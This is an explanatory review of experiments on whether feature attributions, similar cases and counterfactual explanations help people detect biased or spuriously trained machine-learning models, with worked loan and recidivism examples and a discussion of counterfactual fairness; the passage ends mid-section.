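# Do Example-Based and Counterfactual Explanations Help People Detect Unfair or Spuriously Trained Models?

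## What would a person have to see to detect a flawed model?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether an X-ray shows arthritis. A model can predict well and still rely on information it should not use. Researchers have built many tools that explain single predictions, partly hoping that a loan officer, a doctor or an auditor would spot such a flaw by reading the explanations. Experimenters test this by showing participants a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and asking for a judgement. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used small or simple models.

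### Protected attributes, proxies and spurious features

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that a decision should not depend on. In United States lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. A model that takes gender as an input and uses it to score women lower has a direct bias.

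A proxy feature is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, and bias that reaches people through a proxy is called indirect bias. For example, an employer who never asks about gender can still learn it from a CV that names a women's college. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, along with zip code as a proxy for race and length of credit history as a proxy for age.

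Whether US credit law prohibits indirect bias is in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. The CFPB explains in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that it removed the test because the statute does not authorize such claims. Lenders still may not intentionally use neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two organizations sued over the change in October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

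A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. If every photograph of a wolf in a collection has snow in it, a model can learn to recognize snow instead of wolves. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the medical example of a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. The tag has no bearing on a patient's bones, but it may predict the diagnosis if one hospital sent most of the sick patients. Judging that a feature is spurious requires knowledge of the field.

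High test accuracy can hide all of these flaws, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. If the tag is correlated with arthritis in the training X-rays, it is correlated with arthritis in the test X-rays too, and the model scores well until a hospital with different tags adopts it. Similarly, if a lender charged women higher interest for years and more of them paid late as a result, the test records contain that pattern too, so a model that scores women lower will match the records more often than one that ignores gender. If the records list a women's college, a model could use it as a less precise proxy for gender.

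Removing a flaw may also barely change accuracy. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using data with a known racial bias, then retrained it after processing the data to reduce that bias. The weight on being African American fell from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero would mean no effect. Accuracy was 67.1% before and 67.6% after, so nobody could have identified the more biased model from accuracy alone.

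### One applicant, several explanations

An invented lender makes the differences between explanations easier to see. Its model computes a score from four inputs:

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 2 \times \text{loan} - 5 \times \text{late payments} - 6 \times \text{woman}$$

Income and loan are in thousands of dollars, and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Ana earns 44,000 dollars a year, wants to borrow 8,000 and has made one late payment. Her score is 44 − 16 − 5 − 6 = 17, so the lender refuses her. A man with the same figures would score 23 and get the loan.

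Ana and the loan officer do not see the formula. They might see one of these:

| Explanation | What it would show for Ana |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Income +44, loan amount −16, gender −6, late payment −5 |
| Case-based | Ruth, a past applicant, earned 43,000 dollars, borrowed 8,000 and had one late payment. She repaid late. |
| Counterfactual | Ana would have got the loan with an income of 47,000 dollars, or a loan of 6,500, or no late payment, or if she had been a man. |
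| Training-point ranking | The five past borrowers with the most influence on the refusal: four women and one man, all of whom repaid late |

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the calculation is short. Goyal and colleagues put the applicant's values on a common scale and multiply each by its weight. For a category such as occupation, they use the weight of the category that applies. Ana's attribution clearly shows gender as a factor, but not that it decided the outcome. Gender's six points look minor beside the sixteen for the loan amount, and a reader has to do some arithmetic to notice that she missed the threshold by three. With images, each pixel gets a score and the scores usually appear as a heat map, so the reader must also work out what the bright patch depicts. For large neural networks, software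 has to estimate the contributions, and the estimate can be wrong.

A case-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) gives one for Sarah, a fictional driver whose insurer denied her its cheapest rate. The explanation describes Claire, a previous customer of about the same age, mileage and driving experience, who had an accident in the following year. Ruth's case is the same kind of explanation for Ana. Ruth and Ana are both women, but they also have nearly the same income, loan and payment history, so a reader can't tell from Ruth's case whether gender affected the decision. The reader would also need to see a man with Ana's figures whom the model approved.

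A deeper problem with the single nearest case is that software typically finds it by measuring distances in the training data, without using the model. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) note in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* that their case-based explanations would therefore be the same for a fair and an unfair system. If the lender removed the gender penalty, Ana's file would still show Ruth. In a richer version, Dodge and colleagues took the past cases that exactly matched the new one and showed what percentage had the predicted outcome. A percentage near 50 suggests a close call but doesn't show why it was close.

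A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would alter the prediction. Binns and colleagues call this style "sensitivity", because it reports how much each input would have to change to alter the decision. For images, the counterfactual is an altered picture. Ana's counterfactual is the most direct evidence in the table, because it shows that changing only her gender would change the decision. But it depends on her score being close to the threshold. Only women who score from 14 to just under 20, and men who score from 20 to just under 26, would get a different decision if their gender changed. A woman who earned 34,000 dollars and otherwise matched Ana would score 7, and a man with the same finances would score 13. The lender would refuse both, so the woman's counterfactual would not mention gender, although she lost the same six points as Ana. Designers can also hide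 the flaw by accident, because a tool that listed only changes Ana could realistically make would leave gender out.

A training-point ranking lists the training examples estimated to have most influenced a prediction. One way to estimate this is with influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. Ana's list depends on the model as well as the data, so it could change if the lender retrained without gender. Whether four women out of five is suspicious depends on facts outside the list. If women make up 80% of all the late payers in the records, picking five late payers at random would give four women on average. The borrowers might also share a loan size or a region, and the ranking does not identify which trait mattered.

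The experiments also use two other types of explanation. Demographic explanations, the last type in the classification by Binns and colleagues, give statistics for groups, such as that 60% of past women borrowers repaid late. This describes the borrowers but does not show how much weight the model puts on gender. Concept-based explanations show how strongly a model responds to a property people can recognise, such as stripes in a photograph. They suit images, where inputs do not have names like "income". Someone has to choose the property beforehand, so a radiologist who never thought of hospital tags would not test for them.

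Now suppose the lender replaces gender with the applicant's college, and the model takes six points off for women's colleges. Ana's attribution now lists her college with −6 beside it, and her counterfactual is that she would have got the loan had she studied elsewhere. Both are accurate, but the word "gender" appears in neither. A reader who does not know that the college admits only women will take the penalty as an odd judgment about education and miss the gender bias.

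### What counts as detection

Experimenters have measured detection in four ways, and a person can pass by one measure while failing by another.

Many studies ask participants to rate fairness. Dodge and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with "How the software made the prediction was fair" from 1 to 7. Binns and colleagues used a five-point scale for five statements about whether participants agreed with the decision, understood the process, found the factors appropriate, thought the process was fair and thought the outcome was deserved. They added the statement about agreement because people in early tests tended to treat questions about justice as asking whether they agreed. Schoeffer and Kuehl object to measuring fairness with a single question and would use several for each aspect of fairness.

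Adebayo and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and why. The written reasons help show whether participants noticed the flaw, since someone may reject a model because its heat maps look blurry without noticing that it relies on a hospital tag.

In other experiments, participants mark features as relevant or irrelevant to the model's predictions. Each mark is right or wrong, so this is the most direct of the four tests. Its drawback is that listing "gender" prompts people to think about gender.

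The remaining measure is what people decide once they have seen the model's advice. Goyal and colleagues asked participants to judge for themselves whether each loan applicant would repay on time, and then calculated

$$\text{parity} = \frac{\text{share of women judged likely to repay on time}}{\text{share of men judged likely to repay on time}}$$

Participants saw five women and five men at a time. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so its parity was 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. US anti-discrimination practice treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A participant who approved one of the women the model predicted would not repay on time, and otherwise followed the model, would reach a parity of 1. A participant who approved all ten applicants without noticing any bias would also reach 1, so fair decisions do not prove that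 someone found the bias.

Fairness ratings have a similar weakness. People who read an explanation of Ana's refusal and rate the model 3 out of 7 may have noticed the gender penalty. Or they may dislike seeing anyone refused, object to computers making such decisions, or find the wording cold, in which case they would give a sound model a 3 as well. Schoeffer and Kuehl argue that an effective explanation should raise perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair. They proposed an experiment in which half the participants see decisions from a loan model with equal approval rates for men and women, and half see decisions from a model that relies mostly or entirely on gender. A control group gets no explanation.

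A useful explanation must lower ratings of flawed models more than ratings of sound ones. Suppose the control group rates a flawed model and a sound model at 5 each. Explanation A lowers both ratings to 3, while explanation B lowers only the flawed model's rating to 3. Only B meets the requirement, but A and B would look equally good in an experiment that included only the flawed model.

The same logic applies when people give a yes-or-no answer. Let 100 people judge a model that uses gender and another 100 judge a model that does not, with these invented results:

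| | Participant judges that the model uses gender | Participant judges that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses gender** | Hit: 70 with A, 70 with B | Miss: 30 with A, 30 with B |
| **Model does not use gender** | False alarm: 65 with A, 20 with B | Correct rejection: 35 with A, 80 with B |

A false alarm is a judgement that a model relies on a feature when it does not. The hit rate is hits divided by the number of flawed models judged, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by the number of sound ones, the definitions that *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) takes from signal detection theory. This theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the readiness to say yes (response bias). *Measuring the Human Contribution When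 AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas, where *H* is the hit rate, *FA* the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Sensitivity *d′* is about 1.37 for explanation B but 0.14 for A, barely above the zero expected from guessing. The criterion *c* for A is −0.45, which indicates a leaning towards "yes". A mostly made people suspicious, and they would have scored well for that on a test that counted only hits. Small samples need a correction because a participant who catches four flawed models out of four has a hit rate of 1 and an infinite *d′*. Adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed models changes that rate to 4.5 / 5, or 0.9.

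### Why experimenters plant flaws

To fill in such a table, an experimenter has to know whether the model uses gender. With a bank's own model, perhaps nobody knows for certain, and people may disagree about what counts as unfair. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the human supervision of AI and points out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can call any answer a hit. Schoeffer and Kuehl add that participants have to share that standard. Someone who sees nothing wrong with using gender will not object to it, however clear the explanation.

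Most experimenters therefore build the flaw themselves. Goyal and colleagues took real loan records that contained no gender and assigned one to each borrower, so that women had two on-time repayments for every three late ones and men had the reverse. Adebayo and colleagues describe pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty and training a model on the result. They confirmed that the model relied on the tag by measuring how often adding it switched a prediction, which they call the "spurious score". They also trained normal models that passed the same check, because measuring false alarms requires a sound model. Dodge and colleagues reduced the bias they found in the data. This is closer to practice, but the comparison is less clear because the less biased model still put a small weight on race, so a participant who called it unfair was not clearly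 wrong.

Planting a flaw in the model makes a study less realistic. The experimenter chooses how large and how visible the flaw is, and a single gender penalty is much simpler than a bias spread across dozens of correlated inputs, so people who find a planted flaw might miss a natural one.

How much participants know in advance also matters. A blinded participant is not told which flaw might be present. Adebayo and colleagues have in mind an engineer who receives a finished arthritis model that will be used in a hospital and does not know that it relies on the tags.

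## Do similar cases or counterfactuals show people that a model uses race?

Most experiments on explanations and fairness compare the same four styles, which come from a study that used no model. Binns and colleagues wanted explanations that could meet the European requirement to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. They sorted the existing proposals into input influence (a feature attribution), sensitivity (a counterfactual), case-based and demographic, and wrote examples of each by hand. The examples covered loans, promotions at work, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and every decision went against the person. The study had no planted bias, so it could not test whether participants would detect one, but their responses show what people object to when they read such explanations.

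### Why styles mattered mainly side by side

In the lab study, 19 people in a British city each thought aloud while working through 15 cases. Reactions to the use of gender were split. One participant complained that an explanation made gender determine "how you act, how you operate". Another found it understandable that an insurer would refuse a young man its cheap rate, because young men have more accidents.

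Participants responded well to counterfactuals that showed how the person could have got a different outcome. One participant read that a borrower would have been approved with a higher income or a smaller loan, and thought this was the right way to turn someone down. When the reason was something the person could not control, participants tended to call the outcome undeserved. Another objection concerned similar cases. A participant argued that one employee's poor performance after a promotion is weak evidence about the next candidate, because it may have had other causes.

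Binns and colleagues then ran a between-subjects study with 325 people recruited online, split into five groups of 65. Each group read 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The style hardly affected the ratings. It made a significant difference only to ratings of how fair the process was, in the loan cases, and of how appropriate the factors were.

Another 65 people saw all four styles (a within-subjects design). They read about four lenders or four insurers that had turned applicants down, and each company explained its decisions in a different style. This time the style affected people's ratings, with case-based explanations scoring lower than counterfactuals on whether the process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate. In the loan cases, they also scored lower on whether the applicant deserved the outcome.

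Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see the same style of explanation get used to it and pay attention to the applicant instead. An anecdote about another driver's accident looks weak next to a statement that fewer miles would have earned the cheap rate, but may seem like an ordinary reason on its own. They also suggest that people have firm views about which inputs a decision should use. All the case descriptions listed the same inputs, so a participant who disliked one of them could object without reading the explanation.

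If the second account is right, explanations add little when people can already see the protected attribute. The between-subjects result is also closer to real lending, where most applicants get one explanation from one company, although a careful borrower might collect several.

The five ratings were also correlated. People who thought the process was fair tended to think the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.69). People who said they understood the process also tended to approve of the factors it used (0.40), which Binns and colleagues had not expected. It is therefore hard to tell from a low fairness score which part of the decision someone disliked.

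### A real model, with and without most of its racial bias

Dodge and colleagues used the four styles to explain the predictions of a real model, which they trained on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior convictions and whether the defendant had juvenile convictions. For simplicity, they included only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Half the participants saw predictions from the original model, which gave being African-American a weight of 0.177, and half saw predictions from the debiased version.

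In September 2018 they recruited 160 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The two models and four explanation styles made eight groups of about 20 people each. For each of six defendants, participants read the file, made their own prediction, saw the software's prediction with an explanation, rated how fair it was from 1 to 7 and gave a reason.

For 23 defendants in the test data, changing only their race changed the original model's prediction. Dodge and colleagues say these cases have "disparate impact". In US law that phrase usually refers to a neutral policy with unequal results, but these predictions depend directly on race, so "race-flip cases" is a clearer name. After removing duplicates, they had eight race-flip cases. Each participant saw six cases, two from these eight and four from a set of 16 ordinary cases.

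The software predicted that Iliana, an African-American defendant aged 18 to 29, would reoffend. These are the main points of the four explanations for her, from the original model:

| Style | What participants read about Iliana |
|---|---|
| Input influence | One plus sign beside "African-American" and a zero beside "Caucasian"; four plus signs beside her age group |
| Demographic | 55% of past African-American defendants reoffended, against 40% of Caucasian ones; 58% of her age group did |
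| Sensitivity | If she had been Caucasian, or older than 39, the prediction would have been that she would not reoffend |
| Case-based | Ten past defendants were identical to her, and six of them reoffended |

The first two styles are global, meaning they describe the model or the data as a whole and are almost the same for every defendant. The other two are local, because they concern Iliana. Only the counterfactual shows that her race decided the outcome. The case-based explanation can't show whether race mattered, because all ten past defendants shared Iliana's race. Ruth's case had the same limitation for Ana.

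Participants rated race-flip cases as less fair than ordinary ones, and this was by far the clearest result (F = 103.25, p < 0.001). They also rated the original model's predictions as less fair than the debiased model's (p = 0.03). The gap between race-flip and ordinary cases was wider with the two local styles, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The overall test of whether the gap depended on style was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In pairwise comparisons, counterfactuals produced a wider gap than input influence (p = 0.02) and perhaps than demographic explanations (p = 0.07). Case-based explanations perhaps also produced a wider gap than input influence (p = 0.07).

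Dodge and colleagues expected counterfactuals to stand out most with the original model, where race had the most weight. The averages were consistent with this, but the first test found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.66).

The comparison favours local styles from the start, so their advantage calls for caution. A global explanation hardly changes from one defendant to the next, so it can't do much to make one case look worse than another. Yet readers of the global input-influence explanation could see in all six trials that the original model counted being African-American towards reoffending, while readers of counterfactuals could see it in only two. Dodge and colleagues asked only about fairness. If they had asked "does this software use race?", the global style might well have done better.

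Race-flip cases are also close to the model's decision threshold, and people may dislike close calls for reasons unrelated to race. A participant who reads that six out of ten people like Iliana reoffended might think that 60% is too low to justify the prediction, whatever her race. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap in ratings is a reaction to race and how much to uncertainty. The experiment could have compared race-flip cases with white defendants whom the model only just predicted would reoffend. Those defendants are equally close to the threshold, but changing their race to African-American doesn't change the prediction. If participants had rated race-flip cases lower than those, there would be much stronger evidence that they detected the model's use of race. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that any explanation style works better than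 showing the prediction alone.

Case-based explanations got the lowest fairness ratings overall, for both the original and the debiased model. The difference was marginal (p = 0.06 against input influence explanations and p = 0.08 against demographic explanations). The ratings were probably low because the format shows how weak the evidence is. "Six out of ten" sounds like a poor basis for predicting someone's future whether or not the model is biased, so the low ratings don't help people detect bias.

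Global explanations, by contrast, made people more confident that they understood the model, which led them to see it as fairer, according to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review of this literature. This was a problem for the half of participants who saw the original model, which was unfair.

### People who don't mind the use of race

After the six cases, Dodge and colleagues asked participants what they thought of considering race when predicting criminal risk. Participants rated the idea on five scales between opposites such as "harmful" and "beneficial". About a third (33.1%) considered it fair or were neutral.

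When the analysis took these views into account, the particular effect of counterfactuals on race-flip cases from the original model became significant (p = 0.03), and it depended on the participant's view of race (p = 0.05). Participants read, for example, that Nolan, another defendant, would have got the opposite prediction if he had been Caucasian. Such statements markedly lowered fairness ratings among people who thought using race was unfair. They did not lower ratings among the other participants, who also did not rate the original model as less fair than the debiased one.

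Schoeffer and Kuehl's point that participants must share the experimenter's standard of fairness therefore matters here, since it could apply to one participant in three. A person who reads that sentence about Nolan and still gives a 6 has not necessarily missed anything. Researchers who want to find out whether an explanation reveals the use of race would do better to ask participants directly whether the model uses race, and to ask about fairness separately.

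These statistics should be read cautiously because the groups were small. A third of 20 people is about seven, and each saw two race-flip cases, so the claim about tolerant readers of counterfactuals from the original model depends on roughly 14 ratings. Dodge and colleagues also started with many possible interactions and dropped those that were not significant, which makes a chance finding more likely. And although they call participants' views "prior positions", they measured them at the end of the session, when reading several explanations that mentioned race could already have changed those views. The pattern is plausible and fits the split over gender in the interviews by Binns and colleagues, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

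General attitudes to machine learning had a stronger effect on ratings than attitudes to race (F = 17.31 against 6.43). Some participants gave much the same rating to every case. One trusted the software because objective data is better than "subjective opinions", while others thought it unfair to generalise from statistics at all. People who trusted machine learning also gave particularly high ratings when they read input-influence explanations. The ratings of such participants reflect an opinion they already held, which an explanation of a single defendant was unlikely to change.

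Telling people outright about injustice may not change their ratings much either. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), some participants read a statement that hiring decisions are unjust to marginalized groups. They rated the procedural fairness of hiring 0.29 points lower than people who had not read it. Their other judgments about the fairness of hiring did not change.

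### How often would a counterfactual mention race?

Participants in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues saw a race-flip case in every third trial. Someone auditing the same model would see one far less often. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, uses the published figures to work out how much less often.

A logistic regression adds up its weighted inputs to a total *z* and converts it into a probability of reoffending:

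$$P(\text{reoffends}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The model predicts reoffending when this is above 50%, which means when *z* is above zero. Being African-American adds 0.177 to *z*. Changing an African-American defendant to Caucasian removes that 0.177, so the prediction flips only if *z* was between 0 and 0.177 to begin with. At the top of that range the model's confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.177}} \approx 0.544$$

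The same argument applies in reverse to Caucasian defendants, whose prediction flips only if the model was less than 54.4% confident that they would *not* reoffend. Dodge and colleagues report an average confidence of 52% for their race-flip cases and a maximum of 54%, as the formula implies.

As with Ana's loan, race appears in the counterfactual only for people near the threshold, even though the model's weight on race raises the predicted odds of reoffending by about 19% for every African-American defendant.

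The paper counts 23 race-flip cases and 992 ordinary ones in the test data, so race-flip cases made up about 2.3% of the total, or one in 44. In the experiment they made up a third of the trials, nearly 15 times their natural share. Dodge and colleagues had a good reason for this, since they wanted to compare reactions to the two kinds of case and could show each person only six. But if they had drawn the six at random, the chance of including at least one race-flip case would have been

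$$1 - \left(\frac{992}{1015}\right)^6 \approx 0.13$$

About 87% of participants would then have read six accurate counterfactuals without learning that race could change a prediction. An auditor would need to read about 31 randomly chosen explanations for a 50% chance of seeing one that mentions race, and about 131 for a 95% chance.

These numbers come from one model with a fairly small weight on race. With a weight of 1, changing a person's race could flip predictions made with up to 73% confidence, and a reader would come across a flip sooner. The share of predictions that flip also depends on how many people are near the threshold. An auditor with access to the model can use a program to change the race in every file and list the predictions that flip, which is how Dodge and colleagues found their 23 cases.

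The format of the explanation matters as well. The version in this experiment tried changing each input in turn and reported every change to one input that would alter the prediction. For Iliana this produced two, one for race and one for age. Many tools would show only one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses this as the "Rashomon problem", in which a decision has no unique counterfactual explanation, so somebody has to choose which to provide. Much of the debate about that choice concerns how to help people get a better result next time, for example by showing the change that is easiest for them to make. Neither of Iliana's changes would help her much with that, because she can't change her race and would have to wait until she was 40 for the age change.

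The choice of which counterfactual to show creates a legal problem for someone who wants to contest a decision as discriminatory, because the one they receive may be true but leave out the grounds for their complaint. If a model uses a proxy feature, as in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, even a complete list of the single changes that would change the decision can leave out race.

### Larger and later experiments

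Not every study has found low ratings for case-based explanations. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) describes a hiring experiment from May 2023 with 3,068 participants in the final analysis. Each participant read a single scenario in which an AI system or a human expert assessed a strong or a weak job candidate. The recommendation came with no explanation, an explanation in one of the four styles, or one in a fifth style that presented the results of an audit of the system. Participants then rated its fairness from −3 to 3, with no zero.

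Demographic explanations did worst. When the AI system made the decision, people rated counterfactuals and audit results as significantly fairer than demographic explanations. Case-based explanations were not significantly worse than any other style. Each person saw only one explanation, so this finding fits the between-subjects result of Binns and colleagues, who also found little difference between styles when people could not compare them. It fits less well with the result of Dodge and colleagues, whose participants also saw only one style, but saw it six times.

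Style had a small effect, accounting for about 1.6% of the variation in fairness ratings among people who read about the AI system. It had no significant effect when a human expert made the recommendation. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the outcome made sense. They gave low ratings when the system turned down a strong candidate or recommended a weak one.

*Who Made That Decision and Why?* also reports that, in earlier work, explanations hardly affected fairness ratings when the outcome was negative. All the cases that Binns and colleagues wrote had negative outcomes, which may be another reason their large study found so little. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) also used only refused loans and measured how understandable, fair and trustworthy people found the decisions.

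These studies measure how acceptable an explanation makes a decision look, and for that purpose a higher rating is a good result. The audit result shows why this is the wrong measure for detection. Reading that a system had passed an audit raised fairness ratings compared with no explanation. But participants could not check the audit and learned nothing about how the system treated the candidate, so they could have read the same statement about a biased system.

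*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment that showed people similar cases alongside a model's predictions. The experiment used records of law graduates who took the US bar exam. Its model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Since most people pass, the model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

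The 83 participants each judged eight candidates, and everything they saw on the screen was true. A baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of the three most similar past candidates.

The third group agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. A larger share of its errors came from following the model (89.3% compared with 75.3%). It also trusted the model more than the baseline group did. On a seven-point scale, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on average, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias and of bias in general did not differ significantly.

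In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either group with extra information. Only three of 83 people got part of the rule right, and nobody got all of it.

The experiment cannot show that the similar cases caused the harm, because participants saw them together with the charts. Correll and colleagues also meant their display to mislead. But they followed standard practice in showing how the similar candidates had actually done in the exam, rather than what the model had predicted for them. Most Black men in the records passed, so a reader could look at a Black man who the model predicted would fail, see similar candidates who had passed, and not know that the model would have predicted failure for every Black man among them. Binns and colleagues also used real outcomes, in the sense that their example driver had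 an accident, and so did Dodge and colleagues with their ten defendants. People can use real outcomes to judge whether a prediction is plausible, but to notice that a model treats races differently, they would need to see its predictions for similar people of different races.

Other recent work shows people a summary of a model's bias instead of single cases. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation, and 11.1 with the recommendation and chart. Daish and colleagues conclude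 that the chart made decisions fairer than unaided ones.

The design makes that conclusion doubtful. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. With only four candidates of each race in the first condition, a single mistake changes a participant's accuracy for one race by 25 points, so large gaps arise by luck. Calculated from the published design, the average gaps for people with no racial bias who were right 60% of the time would be about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The gaps that Daish and colleagues measured are no bigger. They judged from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but equal numbers of decisions would have removed that concern. The study also provides little evidence about detection, because the researchers generated the charts with random numbers and balanced the recommendations across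 races, which left participants no real bias to find.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, planted biases in invented data about job seekers. Their dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies combines both kinds of explanation at the level of whole groups. One number gives the share of candidates whose suggestion would change if, for example, their gender changed. Another shows how often similar candidates got the same suggestion. Readers therefore don't have to find a revealing case by chance. For the recidivism data, such a dashboard would immediately show that race decided about 2.3% of predictions, but such a low figure could also reassure someone who did not know that the model counted race against every African-American defendant.

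Seventy people tried the dashboard, half of them human-resources staff and half job seekers. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and the two groups of participants did about equally well. Only the time a person spent on the task significantly predicted success. The dashboard made the search fairly easy because its home page displays the three groups with the worst overall scores. The study had no comparison group that worked without the dashboard. Participants scored low on a test of how the measures worked, with a median of 39.6% before they used the dashboard for their tasks and 43.2% afterwards. How well they thought they understood the measures depended on their prior familiarity with such measures and did not match their test scores.

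## Do people notice bias through a proxy, and do they then decide more fairly?

Dodge and colleagues could find cases where changing a person's race flipped the prediction because race was one of their model's inputs. If a lender leaves gender out of its model, changing only gender will never change the decision, even when the model penalises women heavily through a proxy feature. Readers of the explanations then have to recognise the proxy themselves.

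### Changing gender when the model has no gender input

Take the version of Ana's lender that penalises women's colleges instead of women:

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 2 \times \text{loan} - 5 \times \text{late payments} - 6 \times \text{women's college}$$

Ana went to a women's college, so her score is still 17 and the lender still refuses her. An auditor who changes "woman" to "man" in her file and reruns the model gets the same score, because gender isn't in the formula. Changing gender doesn't affect any other applicant's score either. If a dashboard like the one Verheyden and colleagues tested worked out gender's effect by changing only the gender field, it would report that gender decided 0% of this lender's decisions.

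The altered file also describes someone who could not exist, a male graduate of a college that admits only women. A causal counterfactual avoids this by changing gender and everything that gender affects. It needs a causal model, a diagram of what influences what, with a rule for each influence. In the simplest causal model of Ana's case, gender affects which college a person attends, and the college affects the score. The auditor keeps the facts about Ana that do not depend on gender (her income, loan and payment history), sets gender to "man", and uses the model to work out the rest. The male Ana attends a mixed college, scores 44 − 16 − 5 = 23 and gets the loan, which exposes the bias that changing gender alone missed.

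Kusner and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of fairness in 2017. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss it at length. A prediction is "counterfactually fair" to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every prediction *y* and every alternative group *a′*:

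$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

*Ŷ* is the prediction, *A* is the protected attribute, *X* is the person's other recorded features, and *U* represents the background factors that the causal model doesn't explain. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and recalculating everything it affects. Both sides describe the same person, given her actual features and gender. For Ana, the left side gives a refusal and the right side gives an approval, so the decision fails the test.

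Whether a refusal counts as fair depends on the causal model, though. Beth, another applicant, went to a mixed college, earns 40,000 dollars, wants to borrow 8,000 and has made one late payment. She scores 40 − 16 − 5 = 19, so the lender refuses her. In the simple causal model, a male Beth has the same income and also scores 19, so the refusal is fair. Now suppose that employers pay women 3,000 dollars less for the same work, and that the auditor adds this to the causal model. The male Beth then earns 43,000 dollars and scores 22, so the refusal is unfair, even though nothing about the lender has changed. Choosing between the two causal models requires evidence about pay, which testing the lender's model cannot provide.

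### What a counterfactual can prove about discrimination

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that people should get counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, partly to give them grounds to contest those decisions. Their counterfactuals change some inputs, hold all the others constant and require no knowledge of causes. They claimed that these explanations can provide evidence of discrimination. If a person's counterfactual changes their race, the model's treatment of them depends on race.

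The reasoning rests on how software finds the counterfactual. Given a model *f*, a person's inputs *x* and a desired score *y′*, it looks for altered inputs *x′* that minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the software raises λ until the miss is small enough. The distance *d* penalizes changes to the person's real inputs. Changing race adds to the distance, so the search will change race only if that allows smaller changes elsewhere, which is possible only if race affects the score.

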